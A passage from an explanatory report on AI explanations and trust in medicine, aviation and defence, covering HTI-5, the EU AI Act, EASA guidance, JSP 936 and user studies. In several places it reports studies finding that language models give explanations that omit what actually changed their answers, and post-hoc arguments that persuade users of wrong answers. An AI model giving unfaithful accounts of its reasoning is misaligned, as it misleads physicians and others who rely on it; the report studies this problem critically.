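The two sides were partly arguing about different readers. It is plausible that few clinicians open a model card during a shift, since many users don't even open the sources beside an answer. But Bonta's evidence mainly concerns the hospitals that choose and buy the tools, which can spend weeks on a card. His survey evidence is weak, because members of a health AI coalition may care about transparency more than most, and people can call information important without reading it. The department's argument from missing evidence is also weak, because developers had been under the requirement for less than a year when the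 department made its proposal, which left little time to study how people used the cards. The American Hospital Association, which represents many of the likely readers, also asked the department to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still abolished the model card. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to provide any source attributes or meet the programme's risk management requirements for predictive tools. ONC's reason, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), was that developers had reported that most clinical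 users did not engage with the information.

Developers can still publish model cards, and hospitals can ask for them in contract negotiations. The Legal 500 predicts that many of the removed capabilities will depend on contracts and market expectations. A large hospital group may be able to insist on a model card, but a small clinic has less bargaining power.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, who develop high-risk AI systems, and on deployers, who use them in their work. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as the triage of emergency patients, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

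Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, the input data it needs and relevant information about its training data. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so this requirement seems not to apply to a system that can't explain its output.

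Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not the professional who makes it. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision at her request. This right covers only the uses on the Act's list, excluding critical infrastructure. A patient could use it to question an emergency triage decision. Our apixaban patient probably couldn't,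 because a prescribing assistant would most likely be high-risk as a medical device, not as a listed use. If she could, her physician or the hospital would have to explain the decision using whatever the provider had supplied under Article 13.

None of these articles expressly requires an explanation to report what produced the output. EU data protection law comes closer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person concerned can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. For a language model, that would mean accurately stating what would change its answer, which Mayne and colleagues found models often fail to do. However, this right concerns automated decisions,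 so it may not help when a professional decides after considering the software's advice.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

The AI Act leaves much of civil aviation to separate rules, but those rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what the rules should contain. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers explanations in more detail than the FDA or the AI Act does.

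EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from operational explainability, which is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users at work. These users should get understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produced its result. For each output, a company that seeks approval should:

- establish whether the user needs an explanation, and what for
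- match the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise
- decide when to show the explanation, given how urgent the situation is
- let the user ask for more detail
- make sure that the explanation is valid.

Suppose an assistant advises a controller to turn an aircraft left because it will come too close to another in two minutes. The screen might show only the second aircraft and the point where the paths cross. After the turn, the controller could ask why the assistant had not suggested a descent. For urgent decisions, the FDA regulates the software as a device, while EASA asks the designer to fit the explanation to the time available.

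EASA also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, and to indicate the level of confidence in its output. Users can easily miss the assumption that today's traffic or weather resembles the data used to train and test the model, and monitoring the inputs checks it.

Of all the requirements in these rules, the one for a valid explanation comes closest to requiring a faithful one. If the assistant gave a reason unrelated to how it chose the turn, the explanation would not fit EASA's definition. But the concept paper is guidance, and EASA wrote it mainly for conventional machine-learning models, not language models that write their own explanations. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

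### Understanding in defence

The AI Act does not cover systems that armed forces use solely for military purposes. The UK Ministry of Defence published its own directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The directive puts into practice the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. One of these, understanding, requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. Designers must make the "mechanisms to enable this understanding" an explicit part of the system. NATO adopted a similar principle, explainability and traceability, in 2021.

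Neither principle specifies what a commander must be able to find out about a single recommendation. A design team could try to meet the British one with training, test results, or a screen that shows the age of each sensor reading. The word "appropriately" also leaves room for judgement about how much a commander can understand in a few seconds. A commander could understand the system well in general and still not know about a gap like the one in General Shinghal's example.

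### Which questions the rules cover

A regulator would struggle to enforce a rule that a language model's explanations must be faithful, because researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. A rule requiring records, such as the date of the blood sample and the version of the label, would be easier to enforce because an inspector can check them. Directive 203 already requires US intelligence analysts to describe their sources and state their assumptions, but none of the AI rules in the table requires the equivalent for every output.

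| Rule | Provenance | Assumptions | Confidence | Must an explanation be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, January 2026 (not binding) | Inputs, sources and development data | Missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Validation results, but no figure for each patient | Not expressly; the professional must be able to review the basis |
| HTI-1 model card, until 28 December 2026 | Training and test data | Intended and unsuitable uses | Validation of the whole tool | No; it did not require explanations of single outputs |
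| HTI-5, from 28 December 2026 | No source attributes required | No source attributes required | No source attributes required | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Input and training data, where appropriate | Intended purpose and known limits | Accuracy of the whole system | Not expressly; the provider describes explanation features "where applicable" |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | An explanation must be present, clear and meaningful; faithfulness is not mentioned |
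| EASA concept paper, March 2024 (not binding) | Mainly data records for developers and approvers | Whether inputs are within the design conditions | An indication for the output | It must be valid, which comes close |
| JSP 936, November 2024 | General duty of understanding | General duty of understanding | General duty of understanding | Not expressly; people must have appropriate understanding |

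## Do explanations build deserved trust or only the feeling of it?

Even if a developer follows all of these rules, physicians may still trust the apixaban assistant too much or too little, because the rules cover what the developer discloses and how it designs the system, not the user's attitude towards it.

Researchers studied trust in automation long before language models. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is how well a user's trust matches the system's capability overall. A user overtrusts the system when her trust exceeds its capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an update cut the assistant's accuracy from 95% to 60% and the physician's trust hardly moved, her trust would have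 poor resolution. Functional specificity means trusting some functions more than others. For example, she might trust the assistant to apply the dose rule but not to notice an old blood test.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995 is an example of overtrust. The ship's satellite receiver lost its signal and began estimating the position from speed and heading. The crew kept trusting the position, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before running aground.

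### Trust that depends on the system

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives an account of what makes trust deserved. It argues that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust is warranted if it results from that ability.

Suppose a company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface. A physician who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if it became inaccurate, so her trust is unwarranted even though the model is good and may never fail.

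Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding the system's true reasoning and finding that it matches what good reasoning should look like. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, such as its results in a sound evaluation. A language model's explanation can support intrinsic trust only if it is faithful, and in the cue experiments many explanations left out what had changed the answer.

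They also hold that trust requires risk. When a volunteer rates her trust in a system but loses nothing if it is wrong, she is reporting something weaker than a physician's trust in a dose she must sign for.

### What armed forces, hospitals and regulators mean by trust

People in defence use "trust" to mean something close to operational trust, a trained user's readiness to act. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a panel about drone defence at a US Air Force conference. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, said that trust is crucial when an attack leaves only seconds to respond, because the operator has to be willing to press the button. Hiatt has a commercial interest, but he does tie trust to performance, saying the operator has to know that the weapon will stop the drones cheaply and with little collateral damage.

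Medical writers often use words related to trust to describe the software itself. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines trustworthiness as a model's performance and its confidence in its decisions, so a model could be trustworthy in this sense even if no clinician trusted it. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI are broader, with seven requirements that include human oversight, privacy and accountability. In research on automation, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe older definitions that put the operator's ability to understand and predict the system ahead of how well it performs.

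Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of "appropriate" trust. Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research, which also uses the terms warranted, justified and calibrated trust. The differences matter when a vendor claims that its product is trusted, because clinicians may readily act on its output when they shouldn't, or fail to act on it even when the product is highly accurate.

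### Acceptance without discrimination

An explanation creates only the feeling of deserved trust if it makes users accept more outputs without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. For example, a physician's acceptance rate might rise by ten percentage points for both correct and wrong recommendations, leaving the gap between the two rates unchanged. The explanation group in the CSIRO study did worse than this, with higher trust and a smaller gap.

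Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested for this effect in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with 125 participants who had a high-school education. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, that the model DeepSeek R1 gave to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and each correct judgement earned them a small bonus. We calculated the gaps from the paper's figures.

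| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning widened it as much as the arguments for and against did. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations were persuasive but not informative. People who read the arguments for and against did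 accept the fewest wrong answers, which is an advantage in safety-critical work. But each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so chance could account for any of these differences in the gap.

The ratings are better evidence that explanations can produce a mere feeling of understanding. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of R1's reasoning texts. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered. When participants found R1's reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of its answers correct, and only 56% of these judgements were right.

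A smaller experiment favours explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust another party, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. As with Vaccaro and colleagues' result, accuracy could have risen because people agreed more often with a model that was usually right.

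The acceptance gap shows whether an explanation helps but not why. Three questions help find the reason: does trust fall when the system gets worse, does an explanation with no information work as well as a real one, and can the user check the explanation without relying on the model?

### Does trust fall when the system gets worse?

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust, making the system better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

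To test an explanation, researchers also need a group that sees none. Otherwise, trust might fall only because users notice more mistakes, with no help from the explanation. Suppose a hospital tries this with a sound version of the assistant and a version that its engineers have deliberately damaged:

| | Accepted, sound version | Accepted, damaged version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
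| Explanation | 90% | 86% | 4 points |

The explanation raised acceptance of both versions and removed most of the drop in acceptance caused by the damage. A good explanation would have made that drop larger than 15 points.

Experiments on this question have had mixed results. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied how accurate a classifier was and how truthfully its explanations represented it. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and nonsensical explanations could lower trust. These findings are reassuring, but the trust people reported didn't always match the trust they showed in their behaviour, so a hospital that only surveys its staff may misjudge how much they trust a system.

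In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people's estimates of an image classifier's accuracy depended on whether its explanations made sense to a human, independently of the accuracy they had observed. When the explanations made little sense, people underestimated the classifier's accuracy. Explanations can therefore also cause unwarranted distrust, for example if a model has found a real pattern that looks odd to its users.

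### Do empty explanations work as well?

Medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of taking a pill. A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information.

The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed if she gave no reason or the empty one, and 42% if she said she was in a rush. People seem to examine a reason more carefully when the request is more inconvenient.

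Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) modelled their study, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, on the small request. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although she disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got placebos, such as the claim that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

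Four people chose the salad in the group given real explanations and four in the group given placebo explanations, but nobody did in the group given none. On most questions about trust, the typical answer was "neutral" without explanations and "agree" with either kind. The study is very small, however. If the placebo had no effect and four of the 20 people in the placebo and no-explanation groups were always going to choose salad, all four would land in the same group by chance about 9% of the time. There was also no correct lunch, so the study can show that people complied but not that complying was a mistake.

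The placebo had less effect in a larger experiment. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the age at which someone should claim a US Social Security pension, then tested them without help. During practice, one group got real explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group got placebos, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A third group got no explanations.

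In the test, people were off by an average of 2.5 years after real explanations, 3.1 after placebos and 2.9 after none. The placebo group did no better than the group without explanations, yet it was as satisfied with the AI agent as the group with real ones. A developer who measured only satisfaction could not have told the real explanations from the placebos. But the placebo group was no more satisfied with the practice than the group without explanations, so this isn't clear evidence of a placebo effect.

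Shymanski and colleagues summarise other results that also conflict. In one study, placebo explanations made people agree more with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only when people thought they came from a human.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a placebo test on explanations written by language models, which turned the scores behind forecasts of a household's electricity use into fluent prose. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but the researchers report that the presence of text, whatever its content, raised the readers' confidence. However, when the task was to estimate how wrong each forecast was, adding the prose to the scores and accuracy figures did not significantly raise confidence. Because the readers were models, the study is better evidence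 about using language models as judges than about how much an engineer would believe.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted a language model's answers about equally whatever kind of explanation came with them. But when they could compare several responses side by side, false explanations lowered their trust. A physician normally sees one response, so she can't make that comparison.

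None of these experiments involved a dangerous decision. If people behave as they did at the photocopier, an empty reason should be less persuasive to a physician who thinks a dose might cause a bleed. It could still persuade her on the thirtieth routine order of the morning, when nothing prompts her to think about the risk.

### Can the user check the explanation without the model?

If the physician asks the assistant whether its explanation is right, she is relying on the system she wants to test, and GPT-4's replies to the consultants show how persuasive the answer can be. Someone should be able to confirm or refute an explanation without the assistant. In the apixaban case, the physician could check the dose rule and the date of the blood sample this way, but not the statement "I judged the bleeding risk acceptable."

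A physician can apply this test to a single case in a few seconds by asking herself where she would look to confirm a claim. The other two tests, whether trust follows performance and whether a placebo explanation works as well as a real one, require an organisation to study many users and many outputs.

Passing doesn't guarantee that anyone will check, since most people who had links to Theta's sources never opened one. It also doesn't guarantee that a check will find the error, as the dose rule shows.

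An explanation can also fail this test and still support warranted trust. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, the highlighted words prove nothing about the answer, but users' acceptance follows the system's accuracy. However, the physician would have to rely on someone else's assurance that acceptance still follows accuracy after the next update.

### Should the model be simple enough to need no explanation?

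Rudin thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong goal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues for models that people can understand without a separate explanation, such as short lists of rules. An explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, the user doesn't know whether it is wrong in hers. Rudin also denies that simpler models must be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and creatinine. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

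Rudin's argument is very strong for apixaban. A hospital could program the dose rule directly and use a language model only to read the question. With a short rule, the physician also knows which three values to check. Rudin points out that clerical errors in the inputs to COMPAS have affected real decisions, and such errors are harder to find among a hundred inputs than among three.

One objection is that many tasks don't start with a few meaningful variables. Nobody has a short list of rules that can read a mammogram or summarise 40 pages of notes as well as the best opaque models do. Another is that seeing how a model works may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at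 predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded the participants. Rudin could reply that auditors and developers, who have more time, still benefit.

### Is proof that it works enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that medicine has never required the kind of explanation that people demand from AI. To justify a recommendation, an expert has to show how it follows from causal knowledge of the domain, and medicine often lacks that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. Theories that sounded convincing have also led doctors to harmful treatments. London therefore wants careful evidence that a system is accurate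 and reliable for a particular use.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map shows where on an X-ray a model found something important, but not what it found there, so the clinician assumes the model found whatever she would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data. The review *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

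*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a case that shows how validation can mislead. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A neural network was more accurate and had presumably learned the same pattern, which a test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed. If a hospital had used the network to send asthma patients home, some might have died.

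The case supports Rudin, but it only partly refutes London and Ghassemi. A trial that let the model influence care could have exposed the problem, though it might have harmed patients. Researchers found the error by reading a model's rules before anyone used it. When Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians heat maps from biased models, the clinicians barely did better. Inspecting a model can improve its validation, but that doesn't show that explaining each output helps at the bedside.

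### Does a responsible user have a right to reasons?

A third view starts from the physician's responsibility. She signs the order, and if the patient bleeds, she must account for the dose. "The software is usually right" would not satisfy the patient, and it gives her no reasoning to challenge beforehand. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* discusses explainability in terms of four principles of medical ethics: patient autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) accepts some criticisms of current methods but defends explanation as a tool against a loss of human control that clinical validation alone can't prevent.

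London's examples are a good reply, since a doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain how it works either. But she can say why this patient should take it, what the trials found, and what would make her stop prescribing it, and the patient can dispute each of these. The physician needs the same information about apixaban, and can get it from the drug label and a recent blood test without knowing how the model computed its output.

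A right to reasons could backfire. If the law or the hospital requires an explanation with every output, a language model will always produce one, and a physician may feel she has done her duty by reading it. A right to reasons she can check elsewhere would avoid this.

The case for a faithful account is stronger when people dispute how the system decided. A defendant whom a model has rated as dangerous may need to know whether it used his postcode, and he can't learn that from a plausible argument based on his criminal record.

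### What else gives users grounds for trust

Pilots and physicians rely on many devices that don't explain their outputs. Their trust rests partly on a track record, which has to come from similar conditions. Suppose the apixaban assistant has made 300 recommendations at this hospital, and pharmacists have found all of them correct. The error rate is then probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰). But if only ten of those patients had a blood test more than two months old, the record for cases like hers is ten out of ten, which is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. The record also depends on how the pharmacists checked the recommendations. If they confirmed the rule but never repeated a blood test, they would have missed every error caused by an outdated result.

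A physician can learn more about her own patient from a list of known limits. If the list includes a warning not to rely on a creatinine result more than a month old, she can check the date, or software can check it for her. The list covers only the failures that someone has found or foreseen, so the output may still be wrong for a case that breaks none of the limits.

Users can also practise on the system's failures. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, has said that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and the uncrewed aircraft that are to fly with them, according to a summary that accompanies Barrett's article. If the system always performs well in these exercises, operators will learn to accept its outputs, as the Patriot crew did in training. Users can learn what to look for from exercises that include stale data and wrong targets,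 although 20 hours of AI training did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following planted errors. Even after good practice, the physician can only suspect that a result is old, and she still has to find its date.

Finally, people trust human experts partly because someone answers for their mistakes. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) criticize AI companies for marketing their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for failures, and recommend "hopeful skepticism" instead of trust. A named person who must investigate errors has a reason to fix them, so the system may improve for later patients. But that person can help with the current patient only if the physician can reach them before signing the order and they can see the laboratory record.
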